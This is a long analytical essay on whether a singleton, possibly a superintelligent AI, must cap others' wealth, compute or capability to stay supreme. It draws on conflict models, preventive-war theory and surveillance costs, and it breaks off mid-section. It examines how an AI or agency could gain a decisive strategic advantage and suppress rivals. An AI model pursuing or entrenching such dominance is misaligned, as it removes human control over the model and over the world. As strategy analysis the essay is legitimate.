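# Whether a singleton must cap others' compute, wealth and capability to prevent rival powers

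## What a singleton is and why others' growth might threaten it

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) borrowed the term from set theory, where it means a set with one member, to describe possible futures of humanity. The agency could be a government, a machine or something else, as long as nobody within its reach can overthrow it.

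If a singleton lets others grow without limit, one of them may eventually become strong enough to challenge it. A singleton meant to last might therefore have to hold down everyone else's wealth, computing power or technology. That would make it very different from the modest singleton some people hope for, which would block a few catastrophes and otherwise leave everyone free to get rich and invent things.

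### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom says a singleton would be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy. It would also be able to exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

The first power is a demanding requirement, which a government of the whole Earth would fail to meet if independent space colonies or alien civilisations lay within reach of it. But two singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart ever to affect each other. The requirement depends on whether there is a rival, meaning any actor or coalition, inside or outside the singleton's domain, that could come to threaten its supremacy. This category is wide because it includes actors who are weak and friendly today but could become threats later.

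The second power bears directly on growth, because governments can use taxes and control of territory to slow someone's enrichment. Any singleton would therefore have the tools to hold others back, but the definition leaves open whether it would need to use them.

The definition also leaves open what form the agency takes. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human), provided no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. A singleton might even lack a central office. Suppose enough people adopt a moral code that tells them to favour others who follow it, and they can monitor and enforce compliance well enough. It would then be in outsiders' interest to join, and the code could spread to everyone. Bostrom counts the result as a singleton if the code is prescriptive enough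 to coordinate behaviour worldwide.

These forms would differ greatly in how they could suppress a rival. A machine that monitors every factory has options that a republic with voters and courts lacks. Bostrom groups them together because all of them could solve global coordination problems, in which every party would gain if all held back but any party that held back alone would lose out. His examples include arms races, a race to use up the resources of space, and unchosen evolutionary pressures that could lead to terrible outcomes.

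### The appeal of a minimal singleton

A minimal singleton uses its supremacy for a few protective functions and otherwise leaves people and economies alone. Bostrom describes this kind of singleton without naming it. He writes that a superintelligent machine might enforce certain background conditions, for instance to guarantee security, and do so little else that its presence would be "virtually undetectable" in the daily dealings of the people living under it. He warns against assuming that every singleton would have the vices of large human bureaucracies, such as micro-managing and expanding their own powers. *Singleton*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI and rationality, similarly says that a singleton could allow diverse forms of organisation inside itself, but only within "strict limits".

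The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, had sketched something similar a few years earlier under the name "Sysop Scenario", after the system operators who run computer networks. In this scenario, a friendly superintelligence becomes, in effect, the operating system of the Solar System. Somebody who hated interference could do whatever he liked with the matter he controlled, but if he tried to turn it into a laser aimed at another person's house, the system would refuse the command, much as a computer rejects an illegal operation. Yudkowsky concedes that this picture is childishly human, but concludes from it that "omnipotence does not imply meddlesomeness".

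Yudkowsky wants such a system because he fears what would happen without one. Suppose each new superintelligence founds its own independent community, and most of these founders are good. With enough founders, he argues, one will eventually be an aggressor that devours everybody who lacks impregnable defences. If defences were perfect, the rulers of a closed community could create and torture enormous numbers of minds, and nobody could break in to stop them. A single enforcer underneath all the communities would prevent both outcomes. The argument depends on the enforcer being good, and Yudkowsky treats the scenario as a prediction about consequences that better facts could overturn.

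People who fear tyranny worry instead about the singleton itself going bad. When a single state goes bad, others can compete with it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better way to live. Bostrom points out that a bad singleton would face none of these correctives, so a whole civilisation would go bad with it.

A minimal singleton is strong enough to stop an aggressor, and its few jobs seem to leave little room for oppression, but it limits itself to those jobs only by policy. Like any singleton, it has effective control over major features of its domain, so it could do far more than it does, and the people under it have to trust that it will keep choosing not to.

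Even a singleton that keeps its word could restrict others broadly while pursuing a narrow aim. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve possible futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. One is the "Gatekeeper", a superintelligence whose goal is to interfere as little as necessary to prevent the creation of another superintelligence. Its world still has cyborgs and plenty of helper robots with slightly less than human intelligence, but technological progress is "forever stymied". The summary states this outcome in one sentence without arguing for it, so the scenario is weak evidence that a narrow aim must have broad effects. It does illustrate how a narrow aim could have them, because if most later inventions would need a second superintelligence, preventing one would block most of those inventions too.

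### From a lead to lasting supremacy

One route to a singleton that writers on AI discuss is a decisive strategic advantage, a term Bostrom used in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary of the relevant chapter for an online reading group, gives the definition as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A project with this advantage might choose not to dominate the world, and Bostrom asks separately whether a project would get such a lead and whether it would then form a singleton.

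The answer to the first question depends on how far the leader is ahead of everyone else. As Grace summarises the chapter, a faster takeoff (a quicker climb from ordinary AI to superintelligence) would widen that gap. It also matters how quickly ideas spread to followers and how easily a leader who is far ahead can stay there.

The advantage is therefore relative to what others can do. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, another wiki entry, gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 but might be useless for that purpose today. The entry also suggests that domination may require a position that no existing or future attack could overcome, which is a much higher bar than the ability to destroy. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race between states to build superintelligence, says, "Advantage is necessarily relative."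 A leader can keep all its weapons and laboratories and still lose its advantage if others build enough of their own, so their growth might matter to a singleton even when nobody is attacking it.

Recent writing on AI often treats this stage only briefly. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the first actor to develop artificial superintelligence could permanently secure its dominance by stopping all other AI programmes, through threats or military action. The paper cites Bostrom's definition of a singleton at this point. But this restricts only one technology. The dominance would be permanent only if no other technology, and no amount of ordinary wealth, could ever let a rival challenge that actor, which is a large assumption.

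Many people doubt that anyone will get so far ahead. Grace's summary includes a guest note by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who observes that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition. A small group with a technical edge still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, so large groups overtake it unless its edge is big enough to make up for its size. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that well-resourced competitors may always be able to catch up if they can steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system, and have the skill to use and improve it.

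These are objections to the idea that someone will win a decisive lead, whereas the argument about growth assumes that someone already has. But copying and theft would continue after a singleton formed, and would keep reducing its lead unless it acted against them or advanced faster than others could follow.

Bostrom devotes one sentence to how an agency with a decisive lead might treat potential rivals. He writes that it could use its technological superiority to stop others from catching up, "especially in technological areas essential for its security". "Especially" suggests that the agency would take most care over security technologies, but doesn't rule out restricting other technologies too. The sentence is consistent with holding everyone back in everything or only in a handful of weapons. "Essential for its security" is also ambiguous. It might cover only nuclear weapons and superintelligence,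 or it might include the chip plants, power stations and universities that a rival would need to build them. Bostrom says only that the agency could do this, not that it would have to.

He suggests in his note that a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges from emerging. None of these requires anybody to be poor. A singleton that could read or change every intention might let its subjects become very rich, since none of them would ever organise against it. Mind control fits poorly with a minimal singleton, however, and people who want one for the sake of liberty would hardly accept mind control in exchange for an economy left alone.

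### Five things a singleton might limit

The claim that a singleton must hold others back could mean at least five different things, depending on what it limits.

1. Total wealth: a singleton might forbid any person, company or state to own assets worth more than $10 trillion.
2. Growth rate: it might tax every regional economy so that none grew by more than 2% a year.
3. Share of the world total: in the Sysop Scenario of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, each person alive at the time could choose to receive a six-billionth share of the Solar System.
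4. A general input: *Keep The Future Human*, an essay that argues for redirecting AI away from superintelligence, discusses caps on compute, the computing power that AI systems need.
5. One dangerous capability: Tegmark's Gatekeeper forbids a second superintelligence and has no other prohibition among its goals.

The first three are growth caps, which limit how large an actor may become overall, whatever it does with its resources. Limits on an actor's total computing power or general level of technology are also growth caps. The fifth is a capability threshold, which limits one specified danger (or its key input) and allows everything below that limit.

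A limit on compute can be either a growth cap or a capability threshold. A rule that no country may own more than a certain number of chips is a growth cap. A rule against training runs above a certain size, aimed only at superintelligence, is closer to a capability threshold. Compute attracts regulators because hardware is much harder than software to copy or move across borders, and *Keep The Future Human* argues that inspectors could quantify and audit compute with relatively little ambiguity. The essay also predicts that an enormous AI industry would survive under the caps. How far that holds would depend on how much of the economy came to need more compute than the caps allow.

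The three limits on overall size (a fixed ceiling, a limit on growth rates and a limit on shares) have different effects over time. Suppose the singleton's economy is ten times as large as its biggest potential rival's and grows by 3% a year, so that after a century it is about nineteen times its present size. If the rival's wealth is capped at its present level, the ratio between them rises from 10 to 1 to roughly 190 to 1. If the rival also grows at 3%, the ratio stays at 10 to 1. A limit on shares can produce that same ratio, but it treats poorer economies differently. It would let a small economy grow at any rate until it reached its permitted share, whereas a uniform limit on growth rates would prevent it from ever catching up with a richer neighbour that kept growing at the permitted rate.

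Yudkowsky proposed equal shares because he worried that beings able to copy themselves at enormous speed could divide the available resources among so many copies that they all ended up poor, not because he wanted to protect the Sysop from challengers. His remedy was to fix property rights at the start and require a minimum of matter, energy or computing power for each new citizen. A limit on individual actors would protect a singleton only if it could also keep them from combining, since a hundred companies that each stay under a $10 trillion ceiling could still act together.

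A singleton also need not last. An agency could hold Bostrom's two powers for a century and then lose them, and if it were content with a century, it might never need to restrain anyone's economy. It is harder to say which of these limits, if any, a singleton would need to stay supreme indefinitely.

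## The argument from a permanent lead to limits on growth

The case for thinking that a singleton must hold others back has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A singleton must keep its supremacy permanently.
2. Supremacy is relative, so it depends on how strong rivals are compared with the singleton.
3. Rivals can turn wealth and general technology into strength.
4. If the singleton leaves everyone alone, some rival or coalition will at some time grow faster than it does.
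5. Therefore the singleton must limit others' general growth.

Writers on the subject often skip most of these steps. *Paths to singleton*, a blog essay on how advanced AI might concentrate power, assumes that any established singleton would have "adequate incentive and ability" to suppress similarly powerful agents, and concludes that singletons are always stable. It doesn't address how early the suppression would have to start. A singleton that can stop a rival the day before an attack doesn't need to interfere with anyone's economy, but one that must act fifty years ahead probably does.

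### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the singleton is L times as strong as its largest rival, but the rival's continuous annual growth rate is higher by a constant g. After t years, the singleton is L × e^(−gt) times as strong as the rival. The rival catches up when t = (ln L) / g.

If the lead is 100 to 1 and the rival grows 3 percentage points a year faster, the rival catches up in ln 100 / 0.03, or about 154 years. At 1 point a year faster, it takes about 460 years. Because the time depends on the logarithm of the lead, squaring the lead to 10,000 to 1 only doubles the time, to about 307 years at 3 points. A lead of a million to one lasts about 460 years at that rate.

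A large lead takes longer to close, but whether it is permanent depends on growth rates. If the singleton grows at least as fast as everyone else, the ratio of its resources to theirs never falls, and even a modest lead can last indefinitely.

A rival may also become dangerous before it reaches parity. If it needs only a tenth of the singleton's strength, perhaps because it only has to defend its own territory, a lead of 100 to 1 is safe for about 77 years when the rival grows 3 percentage points a year faster, half the time it would take to reach parity.

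### Permanence and unavoidable threats

A literally permanent lead may be impossible. The blog post *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (Technically Exists, 2018) questions whether any agency could prevent all threats to itself, as Bostrom's definition of a singleton requires. It defines a universal inevitable threat as one that eliminates every possible agency whatever that agency does, although the agency may be able to delay it. Candidates include the heat death of the universe (a state of maximum disorder in which nothing can process information), the exhaustion of some resource that every agency needs, and a spontaneous change in the vacuum of space that spreads at the speed of light.

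This is a fair objection to the word "any" in the definition, but it barely affects the argument about growth. As Technically Exists points out, no agency could cause a universal inevitable threat, because that agency would have had a way to avoid it. A rival's rise is therefore never such a threat. The first premise is best read as requiring that no rival displace the singleton for as long as the universe allows agencies to exist, and 460 years is a tiny part of that time. Running out of resources might give a singleton a separate reason to ration growth, but the purpose of rationing would be to postpone the end for everybody.

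### Ratio threats and fixed-level threats

The second premise is plausible for conquest. If one army defeats another because it has more and better drones, the ratio of their strength matters. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes states as trying to preserve their relative power because no central authority protects them, and rising states as a recurring cause of alarm. This applies only partly to a singleton. The singleton's subjects have an authority above them, so they have less reason to arm against one another, but nobody protects the singleton itself.

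Other threats arise once someone reaches a fixed level of capability, however strong the singleton is. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that physicists had discovered a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Any capable science student could then destroy a city, whether the government was a hundred or a million times richer than the student.

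A fixed-level weapon could threaten a singleton's supremacy if it could destroy the singleton's own machinery, or if its owner could deter the singleton from enforcing its rules. The ability to destroy a city is not in itself the ability to take over the world. *Against racing to AGI* discusses the view that a decisive strategic advantage would require a lead large enough to undermine adversaries' nuclear deterrence. Even a far stronger opponent may be unable to command a state with a few warheads that are sure to survive an attack.

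Caps on wealth are a poor defence against fixed-level threats because the cost of reaching a given level of capability tends to fall. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As chips and algorithms improve, more actors can afford a given level of performance, which they call the access effect. Suppose that a devastating weapon costs $10 billion to build today and that the cost halves every two years. An actor whose budget a singleton has frozen at $10 million could afford the weapon in about twenty years.

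*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version of this result. It compares a frontier developer, whose spending on compute grows exponentially, with a developer on a fixed budget who benefits only from shared progress in hardware and algorithms. Effective compute grows exponentially for both, but faster for the frontier developer. Let P(C) be performance with effective compute C, and let b and a be the annual growth factors for the frontier and fixed-budget developers, with b > a > 1. The paper examines whether the gap P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) shrinks to zero as the number of years t increases.

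If performance has an upper bound, the gap between the leader and the rest always closes. In chess, for example, it took great effort to build a computer that could beat Garry Kasparov, but now any budget smartphone can beat a world champion. If performance has no upper bound, then under a mild condition on its growth, the gap closes only when performance rises more slowly than log log C, which is extremely slow. If it rises faster, the leader keeps a lasting advantage.

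Fogelson and colleagues conclude that limits on a rival's compute can sustain a permanent gap in unbounded capabilities but only delay the rival in bounded ones. Restricting others' compute would therefore only delay them from designing a single lethal pathogen, though it could keep a singleton permanently ahead in a war of attrition between systems that keep improving. Growing faster than everyone else wouldn't stop rivals from eventually designing the pathogen either, because the leader in the model already grows faster and the follower still catches up.

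The result is about the long run, and gaps may widen before they close. It also assumes that at least some progress keeps reaching the follower, so it would not apply to a singleton that stopped all diffusion. Many real dangers combine both kinds of threat. Designing a cyberweapon may require only a fixed level of skill, but the number of targets it can hit, or its success against defenders who adapt, may depend on who has more compute.

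A singleton facing fixed-level threats would do better with a capability threshold than with a cap on wealth. Bostrom gives the example of discouraging research on using lasers to enrich uranium, since cheaper bomb fuel would remove one of the main obstacles to building a bomb. He rejects a general halt to technology, which he thinks would be unrealistic and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. But a narrow restriction fails if a bomb can be made from materials as common as glass and batteries. In that case he thinks only extremely effective surveillance of individuals would protect civilisation.

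A cap on wealth could reduce the number of people able to afford a dangerous weapon, but this would probably lower the risk only slightly. Bostrom estimates that when a weapon makes mass destruction very easy, halving the number of people who want to cause it might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because one willing person may be enough. Halving the number who can afford the weapon should have a similarly small effect.

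How much fixed-level threats matter depends on whether such weapons can be discovered. Bostrom regards that as an open question. *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, summarising Hanson (2018), describes the economist Robin Hanson as sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way.

### Waiting until wealth becomes weapons

Even where the threat is conquest, a rival's wealth is at first only latent power. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, argues that developing economic productivity, military capability or science always affects competitive positions. That is probably true, but the argument for growth caps works only if wealth turns into strength so readily that a singleton can't safely wait to see what its owner does with it. How readily this happens is an empirical question, which a later section covers.

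Bostrom's definition requires a singleton to have "the ability to prevent" threats, but not to use it all the time. A singleton might let a region become very rich and step in only if that region started building missiles. Bostrom allows for something like this when he writes that one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on the world in a dire emergency would suffice for his argument about dangerous technology. He does not mention keeping other economies small in that passage.

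*Paths to singleton* observes that an AI project must convert money into something else, such as hardware, before it is useful, and that this can cause complications and delays. Those delays would give a singleton some warning.

The natural reply is that the singleton must act while it still can. Suppose a rival would need five years to turn its factories into a force that could win, inspectors would need one year to notice, and the singleton would need two more to stop it. The singleton can then safely wait for proof, with two years to spare. But as the rival gets richer, it can build the force faster, and stopping it takes longer. Once the rival needs only three years, the margin is gone, and a singleton that waits for proof will be too late.

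I think this rejoinder succeeds, but it falls well short of showing that a singleton must limit general growth. It shows that a singleton can no longer tolerate a rival's latent power once the rival could convert it into actual power as quickly as the singleton could detect the conversion and respond. Until then, the rival can grow freely. The singleton can also postpone that point by inspecting more closely, keeping larger forces ready, or requiring critical industries to stay dispersed so that nobody can convert them quickly.

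A rival might be able to challenge a minimal singleton sooner than the singleton's total wealth would suggest. Suppose the singleton has 100 units of wealth and spends 1 on security. A rival with 2 units can match that spending by devoting half its wealth to weapons, even though the singleton is fifty times richer. A rival that started with 1 unit and grew 3 percentage points a year faster than the singleton would have 2% of the singleton's wealth in about 23 years. The singleton could respond by mobilising its own wealth, but only if it noticed in time. *Paths to singleton* describes the same problem among AI systems, in which a weaker system that specialises in conflict may be able to take resources from a much stronger one that has neglected its defences, if resources are difficult to move from one use to another.

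The argument then depends on monitoring. Bostrom says that whether a dangerous act can be intercepted depends on how long it takes to carry out, how observable its steps are, and whether an observer can distinguish them from behaviour that nobody wants to prohibit. An army is slow to build and easy to see, but a data centre might switch from drug discovery to weapons research without any visible change from outside. Bostrom thinks the warning could be as short as hours or days in bad cases, so the means of interception would have to exist beforehand.

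Bostrom suggests building a surveillance system in advance and keeping most of its powers on standby. In his most intensive version, everyone wears a device that continuously sends video and sound to software that looks for suspicious activity. He calculates that at about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. If the cost falls that low, monitoring would be much cheaper than holding back the world's growth. But he acknowledges that a system on standby may make oppression more likely, because its powers would be available to whoever took control of it. A singleton that relied on such a system could leave the economy alone, but few people would consider that singleton minimal.

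### Who would grow faster?

The fourth premise, that some rival will at some time grow faster than the singleton, is too weak to support the conclusion. If a rival grows 3 percentage points a year faster for thirty years and then slows to the singleton's rate, a 100-to-1 lead shrinks to about 41 to 1 and stays there. The argument needs a rival that grows faster for long enough to close the lead.

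*Paths to singleton* notes that followers may advance faster than the leader because they can research things already known to work, while the leader has to explore the unknown. But that advantage shrinks as they approach the leader, because they have less left to copy. Pilz and colleagues argue that the efficiency gains that help small actors also raise the performance available to large investors, so large investors keep discovering new capabilities first unless performance reaches a ceiling. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on economic growth and existential risk, goes further, predicting that differences between advanced AI systems would probably compound as they gained computing power and improved themselves, until one might dominate the rest. If that system were the singleton, its lead would grow by itself.

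Over very long periods, luck matters too. Suppose the difference between the two growth rates fluctuates from year to year with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If neither side grows faster on average, random walk theory implies that the rival is certain to draw level eventually, though it might take an enormous time. If the singleton grows half a percentage point faster on average, a rival that starts at one-hundredth of its size has only about a 1 in 100 chance of ever drawing level. With fifty such rivals whose growth fluctuates independently, the chance that at least one draws level is about 40 per cent.

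Physical limits constrain growth in the very long run. Growth of 3% a year for 2,000 years would multiply an economy by more than 10²⁵, and no finite region could support such growth indefinitely. If everyone's growth eventually stops, a rival has to catch up before then. A singleton that is still well ahead when growth ends could keep its lead without ever having capped anyone.

Coalitions are a more serious problem. Fifty rivals that each have a hundredth of the singleton's strength together have half of it. If they combined and grew 3 percentage points a year faster than the singleton, they would match it in 23 years, whereas a single rival with the same advantage would need 154. *Paths to singleton* suggests that AI projects with no hope of dominating might share their algorithmic insights and so advance faster than projects that don't take part.

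A minimal singleton that leaves most of the world's wealth in private hands might never have had a 100 to 1 lead in wealth over everyone else combined. Its supremacy would have to rest on something narrower, such as control of the best weapons or the most capable AI, and on how hard it would be for its subjects to combine against it. Ordinary governments are in a similar position, since their citizens together own far more than the army and police do. The argument therefore depends mostly on its third premise, because general growth threatens such a singleton only insofar as it helps others to break its narrower monopoly or to organise.

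Rivals can also arise inside the singleton's own domain. *Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2024) models competing lineages that accumulate power, which raises their chance of winning conflicts over resources. In the model, unchecked political competition in a large society inevitably leaves power and resources in the hands of a few. This suggests that a singleton's subjects would not stay small and scattered if left alone. But a singleton could check political competition without capping total growth.

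An insider may not need wealth to threaten a government. Bostrom recounts that at one point during the 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, the plotters held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. Their power came from positions they already had within the Soviet state, not from outgrowing it, so limits on income would not have stopped them.

### What a cap would have to cover

A singleton might still decide to cap compute. *Why even a civilisation of geniuses would still face capture*, a 2026 post on the EA Forum, describes such a rule in an imaginary society of equally brilliant artificial minds. One gets slightly ahead, uses its advantage to acquire more compute, and begins to crowd out the rest. The others then vote to cap the compute any one agent may hold.

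The author doubts that the rule would work for long, because the advantage would move to better data, more efficient algorithms, control of the physical machines or, most dangerously, influence over whoever writes the rules. The author recommends regulating "what the token is allowed to buy", meaning the ways an agent can turn a resource into power over others, as well as the quantity it holds.

If rivals respond to every cap by turning to another resource, a singleton that begins by capping compute may end up restricting data, algorithms and factories as well. But if the danger lies in what people do with their resources, a singleton could forbid private armies and secret weapons programmes without limiting how much they have. The post is a thought experiment and offers no evidence about how quickly advantages move from one resource to another. It also says that no theory can tell a society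 how strong its restrictions should be.

The rule in the post is also meant to be imposed by the many to restrain whoever is strongest. A singleton that capped everyone else's compute but not its own would reverse this. The post warns that a dominant agent may allow complete freedom on questions it doesn't care about and quietly control the few that matter to it. To the people living under it, such an agent would look very much like a minimal singleton.

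The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises as they stand. Instead of capping others, a singleton could wait and watch, restrict particular weapons, or keep pace, for instance by taxing others' growth and investing the proceeds. Conceptual argument alone can't show which of these would work, because that depends on empirical quantities. If turning a rich economy into a military threat takes a decade and inspectors notice within months, a singleton could let others become very rich. If it takes a week, the singleton might have to limit even a small rival's wealth.

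## What models of conflict say about suppressing a rising rival

The conceptual argument leaves open how much a rival's growth reduces a leader's chance of winning a fight, and when a leader would rather act against a rival now than wait. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of both questions.

### Turning strength into a chance of winning

A contest success function gives each side's chance of winning, based on the strength of each side. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989), the economist Jack Hirshleifer compares two families of these functions. S stands for the leader's strength and R for the rival's.

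In the ratio form, the leader wins with probability p = Sᵐ/(Sᵐ + Rᵐ), where S and R are the leader's and the rival's strengths and m measures how decisive superior strength is. If m = 1, S = 100 and R = 10, p is 0.91. In the difference form, p = 1/(1 + exp(−k(S − R))), where k measures decisiveness instead. With k = 0.02, the same strengths give 0.86.

The two forms respond differently to growth:

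| Strengths (leader, rival) | Ratio form, m = 1 | Difference form, k = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 10 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 and 100 | 0.91 | almost 1 |
| 200 and 50 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

When both sides grow tenfold, the leader's chance of winning stays the same in the ratio form and rises to near certainty in the difference form. In the last row, the leader's strength has doubled while the rival's has grown fivefold, which lowers the leader's chance in the ratio form but raises it in the difference form.

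The reason is that the forms treat luck differently. *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, by Ewerhart and Sun, describes the usual assumption as multiplicative noise, meaning that the effect of chance grows with the forces involved. Hirshleifer's difference form has additive noise, so the effect of chance has a fixed size and matters less as armies grow. Ewerhart and Sun think either assumption may be plausible, depending on the application.

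Hirshleifer expects the ratio form to fit something like an ideal battle, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose their effectiveness. The difference form fits better where the weaker side has refuges, information is poor and the victor gets tired or distracted. Those conditions seem closer to a singleton facing rivals scattered across a planet. But under the difference form, a lead of 90 soldiers is worth the same whether the armies number 100 and 10 or 10,000 and 9,910, which seems implausible for a war of conquest.

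Growth at equal rates doesn't hurt the leader in either form, so a singleton would have to worry only about rivals that grow faster. In the earlier example, a 100-to-1 lead lasts about 154 years against a rival growing 3 percentage points a year faster. If the two strengths start at 100 and 1 and grow at continuous rates of 3% and 6% a year, the leader's chance of winning in the ratio form with m = 1 declines from the start and falls to 90% about seventy years before parity. In the difference form, the absolute gap widens for the first 130 years. With k = 0.02, the leader's chance stays above 99% from about year 30 until less than a year before parity, then drops to 50% at parity. A singleton in that position would be right to feel safe for more than a century, but it would have to watch its rival's growth rate as well as its current chance of winning.

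The size of a safe lead depends on m. For a 99% chance of winning, a leader must be 99 times as strong as its rival if m = 1, but less than five times as strong if m = 3. Hirshleifer points out that the Lanchester equations of military combat are the limiting case, in which the larger force always wins. In that case, a singleton could tolerate a rival almost as strong as itself, provided it could measure their strengths accurately.

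The forms also differ in whether a rival would arm at all. In the ratio form, total disarmament is never stable, because if neither side has any forces, the smallest force raises its owner's chance of winning from a half to certainty. In the difference form, one side may choose to spend nothing. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, with k = 0.04. The first side spends about 66, and the second does best by spending nothing and accepting an expected 7% of the prize. Ewerhart and Sun similarly find that, with many contestants, at most one competes actively when luck plays a large enough part.

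The second side in Hirshleifer's example has no budget limit, so it could afford to fight, but it stays out because winning isn't worth the resources it would take. Rich subjects might likewise never challenge a singleton that valued its supremacy much more than they valued replacing it. This gives the singleton a reason to keep their grievances small, and a minimal singleton might do that better than one that held down their incomes.

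### Why a rising power cannot promise restraint

War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so a peaceful division could leave both better off. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell asks why they sometimes fight anyway, even when each knows everything about the other's strength and aims.

If the balance of power is stable, the leader has no reason to fight. It can offer the rival what the rival would expect to get from a war and keep what the war would have destroyed. A bargain is harder to reach when the rival is growing. The rival might promise not to exploit its future strength, and both sides would prefer such a promise to war. But as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both know that the promise would be worthless once the rival became dominant.

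A simple version shows when this leads to war. Two sides divide a prize worth 1 each year. A war permanently destroys a share c of the prize, and the winner takes the rest. The leader would win a war with probability p this year and p′ in any later year. It values a unit received next year at d units today, where the discount factor d is below 1.

If the leader fights now, its expected total is p(1 − c)/(1 − d). If it waits, the most it can get this year is the whole prize. From next year the rival could expect (1 − p′)(1 − c) a year from war, so the leader has to concede that much to keep the peace. Its total from waiting is therefore at most 1 + d[1 − (1 − p′)(1 − c)]/(1 − d). Fighting now is better when

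d(1 − p′) + p > 1/(1 − c).

This is Powell's inequality for preventive war, rearranged and written from the leader's side. It covers only the special case in which power shifts once, both sides foresee the shift, the leader makes the offers, and the loser of a war is eliminated. Under Powell's general condition, which also covers coups and civil wars, bargaining must break down when the amount one side can secure by force rises from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus. That surplus is whatever would be left over if each side received what it could get by force.

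Suppose p = 0.95, c = 0.2 and d = 0.95. The leader fights only if p′ is below about 0.68. If its chance of winning will fall only to 0.80, it does better to concede 16% of the prize each year and keep the peace.

Powell concludes that large, rapid shifts of power lead to war. A gradual shift of the same size may not lead to war. Replacing d with dⁿ and p′ with the leader's chance in year n extends the inequality to n years ahead. If the leader's chance falls in equal steps from 0.95 to 0.45 over twenty years, and d = 0.95, the inequality doesn't hold for any year ahead, at any point in the decline, so the leader makes concessions peacefully. If the same fall happened in a single year, the leader would fight.

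But the leader tolerates gradual decline in this model only because it discounts the future. With a discount factor of d = 0.99, it prefers war to lasting peace whether the decline takes twenty years or fifty. A singleton meant to last forever would presumably have a discount factor very close to 1, so it would be much less willing to tolerate slow decline than an ordinary government is.

The peaceful outcome would also fail to preserve a singleton, because an agency that has to share control with a rival is no longer one. By the time its chance has fallen to 0.45, the leader in this example is conceding 44% of the prize every year. A state can accept such concessions, as many declining powers have. Powell's model explains when a leader would rather fight than share, but an agency determined to keep its supremacy would not accept sharing.

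The less a singleton would destroy by suppressing a rival, the smaller the threat that would lead it to act. It might not need a war, because police could close a few factories. If suppression destroyed only 2% of the prize, the leader in the example would act whenever its chance was about to fall below roughly 0.93.

That calculation assumes that one act of suppression works permanently. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) criticise such models for not explaining how fighting resolves the commitment problem, short of destroying one side completely. A singleton could hardly destroy its own population, and any region it held back would start growing again. It would have to suppress the region repeatedly, which makes suppression less attractive than if once were enough.

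States face a commitment problem because nobody can enforce agreements between them. A singleton could enforce agreements with a rival inside its domain. For example, it could let a region grow rich on condition that the region accepted permanent inspection and gave up the means to attack. The region's promise would then be credible for as long as the singleton could enforce it, and wealth alone would do little to change the balance of power.

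Powell's treatment of strategic territory supports narrow limits of this sort. Places such as the Golan Heights are sources of military power, so conceding them makes further demands more likely. Powell extends a model by the political scientist James Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that affects their strength. The states never fight if each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly. War becomes possible when one concession, such as handing over a mountain pass, shifts the balance sharply. If the side giving ground sets the terms and war destroys a share c of what is at stake, war requires the other side's chance of victory to jump by at least c/(1 − c), which is 25 percentage points when c = 0.2. A nuclear force that is sure to survive attack might cause a jump that large, but another year of ordinary economic growth almost certainly wouldn't.

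Powell also describes a motive for war that doesn't require a shift in power. Deterrence costs money every year, but winning a war might end that expense. If both sides are very patient, at least one prefers war whenever their combined spending on deterrence exceeds what war would destroy. In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower wrote that the cost of indefinite deterrence "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government".

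This motive is strong for a singleton only if vigilance is expensive. Bostrom estimates that universal surveillance would cost less than 1% of world GDP, which suggests that it need not be. But surveillance on that scale is uncomfortably close to the dictatorial government that Eisenhower named as the alternative to war.

### Deals that enrich both sides

A singleton could slow a rival down without attacking it by refusing to trade or share technology, even where both sides would profit. Political scientists have argued over when states do this in the relative-gains debate. Neoliberal institutionalists expect states to care mainly about how much they gain themselves, and so to find many opportunities to cooperate. Structural realists expect them to worry about who gains more. Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) defended the realist side, arguing that institutionalists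 had underestimated how much the absence of a world government discourages cooperation.

Robert Powell, in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), argued that the two camps needn't disagree about what states want. In his model, states care only about their own absolute gains, but a state that gains more today may be able to use force to take more tomorrow. Cooperation breaks down if fighting would use up few enough resources to make that a real possibility, but the same states cooperate if fighting would use up so much that nobody can exploit a relative gain.

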